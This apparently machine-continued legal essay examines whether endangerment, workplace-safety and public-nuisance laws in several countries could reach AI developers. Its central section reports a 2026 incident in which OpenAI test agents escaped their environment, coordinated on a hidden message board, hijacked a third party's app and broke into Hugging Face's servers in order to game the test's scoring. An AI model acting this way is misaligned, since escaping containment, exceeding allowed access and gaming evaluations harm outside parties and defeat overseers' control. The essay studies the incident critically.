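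An offence like the Clean Air Act's negligent endangerment offence would help against a developer that never tested its model and so did not know about a danger. The prosecutor could argue that any careful developer would have run the test. The maximum of one year in prison is low because the defendant may have meant no harm and noticed no risk, but the charge would reduce the advantage of staying ignorant.

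The rules about individual knowledge would matter a great deal in a large laboratory. Under all three knowing offences, a natural person is responsible only for what he actually knew or believed, so a prosecutor cannot attribute a safety researcher's knowledge to the chief executive. But she can use evidence that an executive took steps to avoid information, such as telling the safety team to stop emailing him test results before a launch. The U.S. Code's clean water and clean air provisions also allow her to charge "any responsible corporate officer".

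All three statutes provide a defence if the endangered person consented to a foreseeable danger of a job or of properly conducted medical or scientific work. This could protect a laboratory whose volunteers agreed to a hazardous experiment. The defence would rarely apply to the release of a model, because the members of the public whom the model might harm have not consented to the danger.

### How often prosecutors use these offences without an injury

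The written sentencing rules give relatively little weight to whether anyone was injured. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Knowing Endangerment Resulting From Mishandling Hazardous or Toxic Substances* (2012) sets a starting point that then corresponded to roughly four to five years in prison for a first offender. It lists actual death or serious injury only as a possible reason for a longer sentence.

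The cases, however, suggest that prosecutors and courts recognise danger more easily once somebody has been hurt, though four are too few to prove a pattern. Workers were ill in both *Protex* and *Borowski*. ELR's *United States v. Elias* (2001) records that an appeals court upheld the endangerment conviction of a fertiliser company's owner in a case where an employee had suffered brain damage from cyanide. Villegas was the only one of these defendants whose conduct had injured nobody, and the trial judge threw out the endangerment verdicts against him.

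Prosecutions are also uncommon. TRAC's *Federal enforcement*, a page of federal court statistics, counts 17 prosecutions and nine convictions under the Clean Air Act's criminal and civil enforcement section for part of fiscal year 2026. That section also covers false reports, unpaid fees and tampering with monitoring equipment, so endangerment can account for only some of them.

### Britain's duty not to expose the public to risk

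Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. Breaching this duty is a crime even if the business needs no permit, and the prosecution does not have to show that the employer broke a more specific rule.

For employers, section 3 comes close to the general endangerment offence that England lacks, and in some ways it is stricter. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the risk, so it does not need to attribute a state of mind to the company.

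The leading case on risk without injury is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). The London museum had not properly maintained its air-cooling system, which put passers-by at risk from legionella, a bacterium that causes a severe form of pneumonia. The trustees argued that the prosecution had to prove that people had been exposed to the bacteria. The Court of Appeal held that "risk" means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not need to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, or even that there were any in the air outside.

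This is much more helpful to a prosecutor than *Davis*, the New York case about the jammed gun, because the museum could not avoid conviction by showing that the bacteria had stayed in the cooling system.

Later courts have required a minimum level of risk. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the section 3 conviction of James Porter, the headmaster of a private school in Wales. A three-year-old boy had jumped from some steps in the school playground, hit his head and later died in hospital after catching an infection. The court held that the risk must be real, rather than fanciful or hypothetical. The steps were not defective, there had been no similar accident, and children meet such risks in everyday life.

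*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned. The House of Lords held that the prosecution has to prove only that the employer exposed someone to a material risk, not exactly what the employer should have done differently. Lord Hope added that the Act is not concerned with trivial or fanciful risks and does not aim to eliminate all risk. In practice, an accident is strong evidence of a material risk, so a prosecutor whose case involves no accident has to explain the danger more fully.

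Once she has done so, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The employer needs to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, but it has to produce the evidence. English courts have long treated a precaution as reasonably practicable unless the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

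### Whether section 3 covers an AI laboratory

The wording of section 3 does not restrict it to machinery, buildings or germs, although these are its usual subjects. Testing models is part of an AI laboratory's business. Suppose a laboratory in London uses a machine with a poorly secured internet connection to test a model that is skilled at attacking industrial equipment. A prosecutor could compare the connection to the museum's cooling system. She might not have to prove that the model ever left the machine if she could prove a real possibility that it would get out and endanger someone's health or safety.

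As with reckless endangerment, the prosecutor would still have to connect the escape to physical harm, since section 3 protects only health and safety. The defence would rely on *Porter* and argue that an escape followed by a choice of target and a successful attack was merely hypothetical. The prosecutor's obvious reply would be test results showing that the model had completed similar attacks in simulation.

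Section 3 is harder to apply to a model's release, because the danger usually depends on a customer's crime. The section does not require the prosecution to prove that the employer caused a death, so the rule in *Kennedy* about free and voluntary acts does not apply directly. But a court would have to accept that a developer "exposes" the public to a risk by giving a dangerous tool to someone else. The defence could also point to section 6 of the same Act, which deals separately with companies that design or supply equipment for use at work. If section 3 already covered every risk from a product after its sale, section 6 would seem to add little.

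The argument for liability is strongest with a hosted model, because answering users' requests is part of the developer's daily business. Publishing weights is also part of the business, but what people do with the weights after downloading them looks less like the developer's own activity. Parliament could settle this by stating that the duty in section 3 includes risks from the foreseeable misuse of a model that an employer supplies.

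If section 3 does apply, section 40 would require the developer, rather than the prosecutor, to explain why it could not reasonably have added a stronger filter, checked users' identities or waited another month. If a competitor had taken the same precaution, that would be strong evidence against the developer. The model's benefits to honest users would matter less than in an American trial, since the main comparison is between the risk and the money, time and effort a precaution would take. Those benefits could still be relevant if the only effective precaution was to withhold the model.

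The Act applies in Great Britain, so it is easier to use against a laboratory with staff there than against a foreign company that only has British customers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other developers have offices there. A convicted company faces an unlimited fine. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence, or if their neglect led to it, and a court can imprison them for up to two years.

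### Reckless exposure in Australia

Australia's model work health and safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form, combines the British duty with something like American recklessness. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people's health and safety at risk. Under section 31, it commits the most serious type of offence if, without a reasonable excuse, it exposes someone to whom it owes such a duty to a risk of death or serious injury or illness, and is reckless about that risk. Some legislatures have since added gross negligence as an alternative to recklessness. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

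The model law also has lesser offences that do not require recklessness. A business that breaches its duty and exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can be guilty of a second-category offence, and a breach alone is enough for the third category. A prosecutor who is unsure whether an executive was reckless can therefore bring a lesser charge without waiting for an injury.

Section 31 of the original model law set maximum penalties of five years in prison for individuals and a fine of three million Australian dollars for companies, and several jurisdictions have raised them. Unlike under section 40 of the British Act, the prosecution has to prove that there was no reasonable excuse. That seems fair given the heavier penalties.

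An AI laboratory that tested a dangerous model in Australia would probably owe the general duty to the public, because testing is clearly work carried out as part of its business. If its managers knew that the test environment was insecure and that an escape could kill someone, section 31 could apply without amendment. Releasing the model would raise the same difficult question as in Britain of whether a customer's later crime is a risk from the developer's work. The prosecutor would also have to prove recklessness, so the company's internal test reports would be as important as in Pennsylvania.

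In 2025 the New South Wales government went further in naming AI, but for a different purpose, when it introduced an amendment on "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms, AI and online platforms. The amendment would require businesses to ensure that the way such a system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk, for example through excessive workloads or intrusive monitoring. A delivery company whose software set impossible schedules would be an obvious target.

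The amendment would apply to an AI laboratory that managed its own staff in this way, but not to a laboratory's decision to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen. To cover that decision, legislators would have to extend the new duty from businesses that use a system to those that supply it, and from the workers the system manages to anyone it might endanger.

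## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: danger without physical injury

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The breach caused no known physical injury. It is a useful test of existing law because the models attacked outsiders and OpenAI has published a good deal of evidence about what its staff knew beforehand.

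OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Two of them were behind the breach: a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI ran the models as agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without supervision, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

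Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and copied four private collections of code. They also took passwords and some internal data, and misused accounts at other companies. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. The effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

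If a person had done all this, prosecutors would probably charge them with hacking. But the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access to a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A prosecutor would do better to ask whether the people who ran the test committed a crime by creating the risk.

### Whether anyone was in physical danger

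Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* requires a danger of death or serious bodily injury, which is the biggest obstacle to a charge under it. OpenAI lists losses of code, passwords and data, and the servers that the agents controlled were processing datasets rather than running a hospital's systems.

The prosecutor could argue that the agents might have attacked something more important. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) warns that the same kind of agent could be pointed at a hospital network, a power grid or a banking system. That is a good reason to worry about the technology, but a court would have to decide what risk this particular test created. The agents were looking for information about a hacking test, which they were unlikely to find in a hospital network.

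However, the agents also attacked a system where they did not expect to find answers. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The application was useful mainly because it was on the public internet and easy to break into. If a hospital's computer had been equally convenient, the agents might have used that instead, and might have disrupted it by accident. An expert could testify that this was possible, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was likely enough to count as a substantial risk to somebody's life.

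Widespread damage to computers was a more realistic danger. One agent altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it, which was never adopted. Many developers download software and models from Hugging Face, so a malicious change to a widely used program could have spread to many computers.

Pennsylvania's offence of risking a catastrophe covers such damage, and after *Scatena* it would not matter that Hugging Face had contained the attack. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the agents risked an "extraordinary disaster", and the theft of passwords and code is probably not one. New Jersey's offence is even less suitable, because its law defines widespread damage in terms of homes and buildings.

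### What OpenAI's staff knew

Recklessness also requires someone to have consciously disregarded the risk. According to OpenAI's account, several warnings reached different groups of employees in the months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, through a flaw in an internal software library | One team noticed the forbidden internet access and the agents' messages to one another |
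| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during a hacking test | Security staff traced the activity to the test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the library until it stopped working | Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Began a new round of hacking tests | OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and allowed the tests to resume |
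| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, or connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". A prosecutor would have to separate the warnings OpenAI missed from any it noticed but failed to act on, because merely missing a warning is not reckless.

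The best date for a prosecutor to charge is probably 7 July, when the tests resumed. By then, OpenAI's investigators knew that agents had taken control of an internal system. Restarting the tests was also a positive act, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had a legal duty to intervene.

OpenAI would reply that it had taken the warning seriously. It removed the password the agents had shared, blocked the flaws it had found and reported one of them to the library's maker. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. Someone who repairs a fault before continuing looks more like a person who made a mistake than one who didn't care about the risk.

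The prosecutor could answer that the agents were the known danger. By the end of June they had already found two ways to defeat the library's controls, so anyone who knew the whole history should have expected them to look for a third. On this argument, fixing one flaw did little to reduce the danger, because the agents were likely to look for others.

It is not clear that anyone knew the whole history. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July investigation did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees separately knew. That case concerned the bank's knowledge of a reporting duty, and courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge to establish a more blameworthy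 state of mind. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code's rule for corporations, the prosecutor would usually need to prove that a board member or senior manager was reckless or recklessly tolerated the conduct.

She would also have to prove that this person was aware of a risk to people's physical safety. A manager could have expected the agents to escape and steal data without imagining that somebody might die. That manager may have been reckless about Hugging Face's property, but this would not be enough for reckless endangerment.

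Some of the most damaging evidence emerged when OpenAI reviewed its records after the breach. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead. A more careful company might have noticed these patterns before July. That would support a charge of negligence, but recklessness requires evidence that somebody did notice them.

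### Whether OpenAI could justify the test

OpenAI has a good reason to test whether its models can hack, because it uses the results to decide what safeguards customers need. It also had a reason to switch off the filters that normally stop a model from attacking computers, since the filters would have hidden what the model could do.

Leaving out a system to watch the agents and alert an employee when they left the test environment seems harder to defend than switching off the filters. Such a system could have worked without interfering with legitimate attempts at a task. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

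A jury would also have to find a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. OpenAI could point out that its competitors had similar problems. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August, according to Slabe. These disclosures make OpenAI look less unusual, although a whole industry can be careless.

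OpenAI has since called the breach a "warning shot". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that in September another OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in a training environment. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. The pause would help it show that it had not ignored the risk.

### Whether an internal test counts as conduct towards the public

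OpenAI did not publish the research model or offer it to anyone outside the company, so it did not release the model in the ordinary sense. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* nevertheless describes the company as having "released" an experimental model in July.

The Model Penal Code's offence does not distinguish between testing a model and releasing it, because running a test is also "conduct". A chemical company can endanger its neighbours with an experiment even if it never intended to sell the product.

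If a new law made it a crime to *release* a dangerous model, and defined release as giving the public access, OpenAI could have run the same test without committing the offence.

### The official response

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malicious intent would help OpenAI defend against a charge of intentional hacking, but not one of recklessness.

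Prosecutors do not need a victim's permission to bring charges, though they would want Hugging Face's records and witnesses. The company had little commercial reason to press for a prosecution. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage and had not sued by late August.

State attorneys general responded mainly with civil powers. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls, and Alabama served a subpoena under its consumer protection laws. Florida already had a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but had opened it over the university shooting. California, Florida and a group of nonprofit organisations have also asked civil courts to act on the danger from OpenAI's models.

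### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe development and testing were a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

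Bonta's description of the breach sounds much like an allegation of recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that some allegedly involved government databases containing sensitive health information, but even those allegations concern information rather than physical injury.

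California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger total by counting every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one, but the order would probably still matter more than the money.

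OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California was singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents. As of 17 November, the day after the state sued, no court had ruled on the claims.

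### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five companies

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Their request is far more drastic than California's. Common Dreams quotes their lawyer, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, as saying that the companies cause a public nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

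The nonprofits bring their claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that diverting resources can sometimes meet the requirement. The companies will probably argue that campaigning against AI is part of some of these groups' normal work.

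The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A public estimate of the risk by an executive would help a prosecutor in a criminal case. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, so the prosecutor would have to connect his estimate to a particular model that his company had tested or released. Amodei could also say that he was building safer models to reduce the same risk.

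The proposed order's breadth is a weakness. A judge persuaded that OpenAI's test environments were unsafe could order the company to secure them, as California asks. But to stop five companies from developing any new model, the judge would have to decide that no lesser precaution was enough and that the danger outweighed everything useful those models might do. Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

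### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began on 1 June, before the breach. The state's attorney general accuses them of deceptive trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

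In late September, the state asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models unless an independent third party had approved its safeguards. The motion is 49 pages long, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The state also asked the court to restrict children's use of ChatGPT, the collection of their data, and claims that the product is safe.

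Florida uses OpenAI's warnings about AI as evidence. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the state's lawyers joking that they are "answering your cry for help" with an order against a "reckless, unacceptably risky product".

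OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. OpenAI can argue that the pause makes the order unnecessary, but it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Even if Florida wins, the order may not cover work in California, because the trade practices law Florida relies on describes injunctions as effective "throughout the state". Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

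### When a public nuisance is a crime

Public nuisance is also a crime in California. Under section 370 of the Penal Code, a nuisance includes anything "injurious to health", or that obstructs the free use of property, if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property by a considerable number of people. Maintaining or committing such a nuisance is a misdemeanor under section 372. California had no general reckless endangerment offence when Moriarty counted the states that did, so this may be the closest substitute available to a San Francisco prosecutor.

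The civil definition is nearly identical, so much of Bonta's evidence would be relevant to a criminal charge. But a prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Bonta only has to show that his account is more likely true than not. The prosecutor would also have to prove intent or criminal negligence under section 20 of the Penal Code. Criminal negligence is a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness.

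The prosecutor would then have to show that the nuisance had already occurred, because a jury can convict a company only for something it has done. A civil judge can also order a company to prevent a future nuisance. Hugging Face is one company, so the prosecutor would need either to show that the breach interfered with a considerable number of its users or to combine the breach with OpenAI's other incidents. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a civil case about a street gang, the California Supreme Court said that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so forcing many people to change their passwords might not be enough.

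A release that had harmed nobody would be harder still to prosecute, although danger can itself be a nuisance at common law. In *R v Lister* (1857), English judges upheld the conviction of two men who stored large quantities of a highly flammable liquid in a London warehouse, because the liquid endangered the neighbours. A California prosecutor could argue that a model that helps terrorists make pathogens is equally incompatible with ordinary life. The defence would reply that section 370 requires actual interference with the enjoyment of life or property, and that the public has gone on enjoying both much as before.

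A conviction would cost OpenAI little, since the usual maximum penalty for a misdemeanor in California is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. An executive might fear the jail term, and the company might fear the publicity, but Bonta can get a more useful order from a civil court. A civil plaintiff can also rely on a breach of the criminal nuisance statute without seeking a conviction, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice.

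### Common nuisance in Canada

Canada's offence of common nuisance is more promising for a prosecutor whose case involves danger to life. Under section 180 of the Criminal Code, a person commits a common nuisance by doing an unlawful act, or failing to carry out a legal duty, and endangering the public as a result. It is a crime if it endangers the public's lives, safety or health, or physically injures someone, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

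In 1987, Thornton gave blood to the Canadian Red Cross although he knew he had tested positive for antibodies to HIV. Screening detected the infection, and the Red Cross set the blood aside. He was still convicted of common nuisance, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction in *R v Thornton* (1993). The Ontario Court of Appeal had reasoned that conduct can endanger the public even when the chance of harm is very small, if the potential harm is catastrophic.

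Both parts of that decision would help a prosecution over the pathogen model. A company that expected its filter to be unreliable could not easily defend itself by saying the filter had worked so far, though it might under New York's decision about the jammed gun. The court's approach also gives proper weight to the size of a disaster, which New York's wording largely excludes. But the infected blood could kill a patient without anyone else committing a crime. A Canadian court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when the danger depends on a terrorist using the model.

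The prosecutor would also have to show that the company broke a legal duty. In Thornton's case, the Supreme Court relied on section 216 of the Criminal Code, which requires reasonable knowledge, skill and care from anyone who gives medical treatment or does another lawful act that may endanger life. Section 216 could cover the release of a model that can help someone make a pathogen. It probably would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because it is hard to show that the test might have killed anyone. Section 180 includes danger to property in its definition of a common nuisance, but that danger alone does not make the nuisance a crime.

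### England's version covers property

In 2022, the British Parliament replaced the common-law crime of public nuisance in England and Wales with section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act. A person commits the new offence by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it, without a reasonable excuse. Serious harm includes death and injury, but also loss of or damage to property and serious inconvenience. The maximum sentence is ten years.

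The law is best known for its use against disruptive protests, but outside workplace safety it is the closest England comes to a general crime of endangering the public. It also suits the breach better than the American offences do. If a company ran a similar test in London, prosecutors would have to prove that a senior manager knew the agents might cause serious damage or disruption to a section of the public and unreasonably took that risk, but not that anyone's life was in danger. If the manager was guilty, the company would be guilty too under the 2026 rule on senior managers.

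She might still fail on the facts of the Hugging Face breach. English courts have not generally treated confidential information as property, so copying it may not count as loss or damage. An attack that shut down a service used by millions of people would be a much clearer case of serious inconvenience. The company would also argue that safety testing gave it a reasonable excuse, and the jury would have to consider whether it had taken sensible precautions.

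### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe, a researcher on AI liability and former lawyer, thinks the breach exposed a gap in the law. He argues that no criminal offence "squarely fits", because the agents did things that would be crimes if a human had done them, but an AI system cannot commit a crime. American and English rules can make a company responsible for a human's guilty mind, but those rules don't fit an AI system's actions or apparent intentions.

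This argument is persuasive for hacking offences. It is weaker against crimes of risk, because those would concern the humans who ran the test, so the prosecutor would not have to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI as if the agents were employees. She would still have to find a sufficiently senior person who understood the risk and, in America, overcome the lack of physical danger.

One way to close the gap, a version of which the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed, would be to treat an AI system as an employee when a company controls it and benefits from its work. Slabe prefers a new offence, partly because the employee rule would ignore how careful the company had been. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which can be difficult. In METR's investigation, researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to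 examine and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

Slabe bases his proposed offence on a British law that makes large organisations responsible for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a level set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include using the system inside the company, so OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that it had never released the research model. The company would then have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

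This would spare prosecutors the hardest part of a recklessness case, which is proving that any one manager had put all the warnings together. OpenAI would instead have to explain why it resumed the tests on 7 July and why the monitoring it used for its products was missing. Slabe describes the result as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He would not go as far as strict liability, which would convict even a company that had done everything right, because he thinks this would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work.

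But the offence would not apply until the harm passed the level set by statute. If a company released a model that could help people make pathogens, and nobody had yet used it for an attack, prosecutors could not bring a case and no court would examine the company's safeguards. Even the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, since Slabe does not say how much harm would be enough. He asks how many near misses the public will tolerate, but his proposal would leave most of them unpunished.

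A legislature could change this by making the offence require exposure to a serious risk instead of harm. The offence would resemble section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, which already requires employers to justify their precautions even if there has been no accident. It would cover the pathogen model from the day of its release. The definition of a serious risk would also matter far more, because a company could no longer point to the absence of harm and would have to defend its safeguards whenever a prosecutor could prove the danger.

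## Offences written for AI in Italy, Canada and Britain

Since 30 September 2026, people in Italy have faced prison if they endanger others by leaving safety measures out of certain AI systems, even if nobody is hurt. Canada's government proposed a crime of making a harmful AI system available, but it would have applied only after the harm occurred. Britain has banned one type of AI tool outright, so prosecutors do not have to prove any danger.

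### What Italy's parliament asked for

The Italian parliament can delegate law-making to the government if it sets the principles the government must follow. It did this for AI in Law 132 of 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which took effect on 10 October that year.

Article 24 gave the Italian government twelve months to define new crimes. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026), these had to cover failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing an AI system, putting it into circulation or using it professionally. The failure had to create a concrete danger (*pericolo concreto*) to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. Intent or negligence would be enough. The government also had to clarify when individuals and companies are responsible, taking into account how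 much control they actually had over the system.

These instructions did not limit the crimes to particular types of AI, so they could have covered a chatbot that helps people make pathogens.

### The crime the government wrote

Italy's cabinet approved a draft in June 2026 and the final text on 4 August, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Riforma 231, AI Act e riordino Corte conti* (2026) reported. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September added article 437-bis to the penal code. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) calls the article the first general criminal provision on the safety of high-risk AI systems.

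Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "high-risk" systems are those whose use can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) cites the European Commission's example that a system that controls traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not.

Under article 437-bis, a person who designs, trains, produces or markets a high-risk system faces one to five years in prison for leaving out required technical safety measures or human oversight if this endangers people's lives or safety, and two to eight years if it endangers state security. Human oversight means that someone can monitor the system, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security.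 Businesses that use such a system are also guilty if they deliberately fail to supervise it and danger results.

Suppose engineers sell a city a traffic-light system that operators cannot override, and a fault turns the lights green in every direction. The crime could be complete even if no car entered the junction. Engineers could also commit it before a system goes on sale, because the article covers design and training.

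When the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, announced the offence, he said it filled gaps in protection that new technology creates, and denied that the government was trying to solve everything with criminal law, according to LaPresse's *Intelligenza artificiale, Nordio annuncia un nuovo reato* (2026). The government's explanatory report, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), adds that the crime punishes a human failure, not the AI system. Prosecutors therefore don't have to find a guilty mind behind an AI agent's actions, which was the problem that worried Slabe.

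The government put the new crime next to article 437, which punishes people who leave out or remove workplace safety equipment. Article 437, in Normattiva's *Approvazione del testo definitivo del Codice Penale* (1930), sets a penalty of six months to five years, and a heavier one if a disaster or accident follows. It does not mention danger, so a prosecutor using the AI offence must also prove that the omission actually put someone at risk.

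### Negligence, intent and companies

Parliament's instructions would have allowed the government to punish ordinary negligence, but the government set the threshold at gross negligence. In its report, the government explains that it did not want to criminalise every departure from a technical standard, because AI changes quickly and national, European and international standards overlap. Courts reduce the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, so the range for endangering people is about eight months to four years and two months. Domani expects much to depend on how serious a breach courts require.

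Even so, the Italian crime covers some developers whom American recklessness laws would not, because gross negligence does not require a defendant to have been aware of the danger. A laboratory that skipped an obvious safety test could be guilty in Italy, although it might avoid a charge of reckless endangerment in Pennsylvania.

Intent can be hard to distinguish from negligence. In 2007 a fire at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin killed seven workers, and prosecutors charged executives with offences including one under article 437. Italy's highest court held in 2014 that executives who had foreseen a fire, but trusted that it would not happen, had caused the deaths negligently rather than intentionally. An AI executive who knew that a safeguard was weak but hoped it would hold would also argue that he was negligent, though under article 437-bis that argument might only shorten his sentence.

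It is less clear whether a defendant charged with the intentional offence must have realised that the omission was dangerous. The explanatory report describes danger as something punishment depends on. Italian law recognises some conditions of punishment that a defendant need not have known about or intended, and a prosecutor could argue that the danger is one of them. I expect courts to resist that reading, because the danger is what makes the omission serious enough to be a crime.

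Italy's general law on corporate responsibility for crimes, Decree 231 of 2001, makes a company liable when a senior manager, or someone a manager supervises, commits a listed offence in the company's interest or to its advantage. Unlike the British rule on senior managers, the decree lets a company defend itself by proving that it had an effective compliance programme. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) therefore advises businesses to document their safety measures, human oversight procedures and decisions.

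The company's fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas". Courts have traditionally set the value of a quota between about €258 and €1,549, so the fine would be roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. A court can also suspend the company's licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or stop it advertising. Losing public contracts could be much worse for a large developer than the fine. The government decided against letting courts close the business, which it considered disproportionate.

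### How real the danger must be

The draft required a concrete danger, as parliament had instructed. Both Mondaq and Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026) describe the final article as requiring only "danger". A prosecutor might argue that the change made the crime easier to prove.

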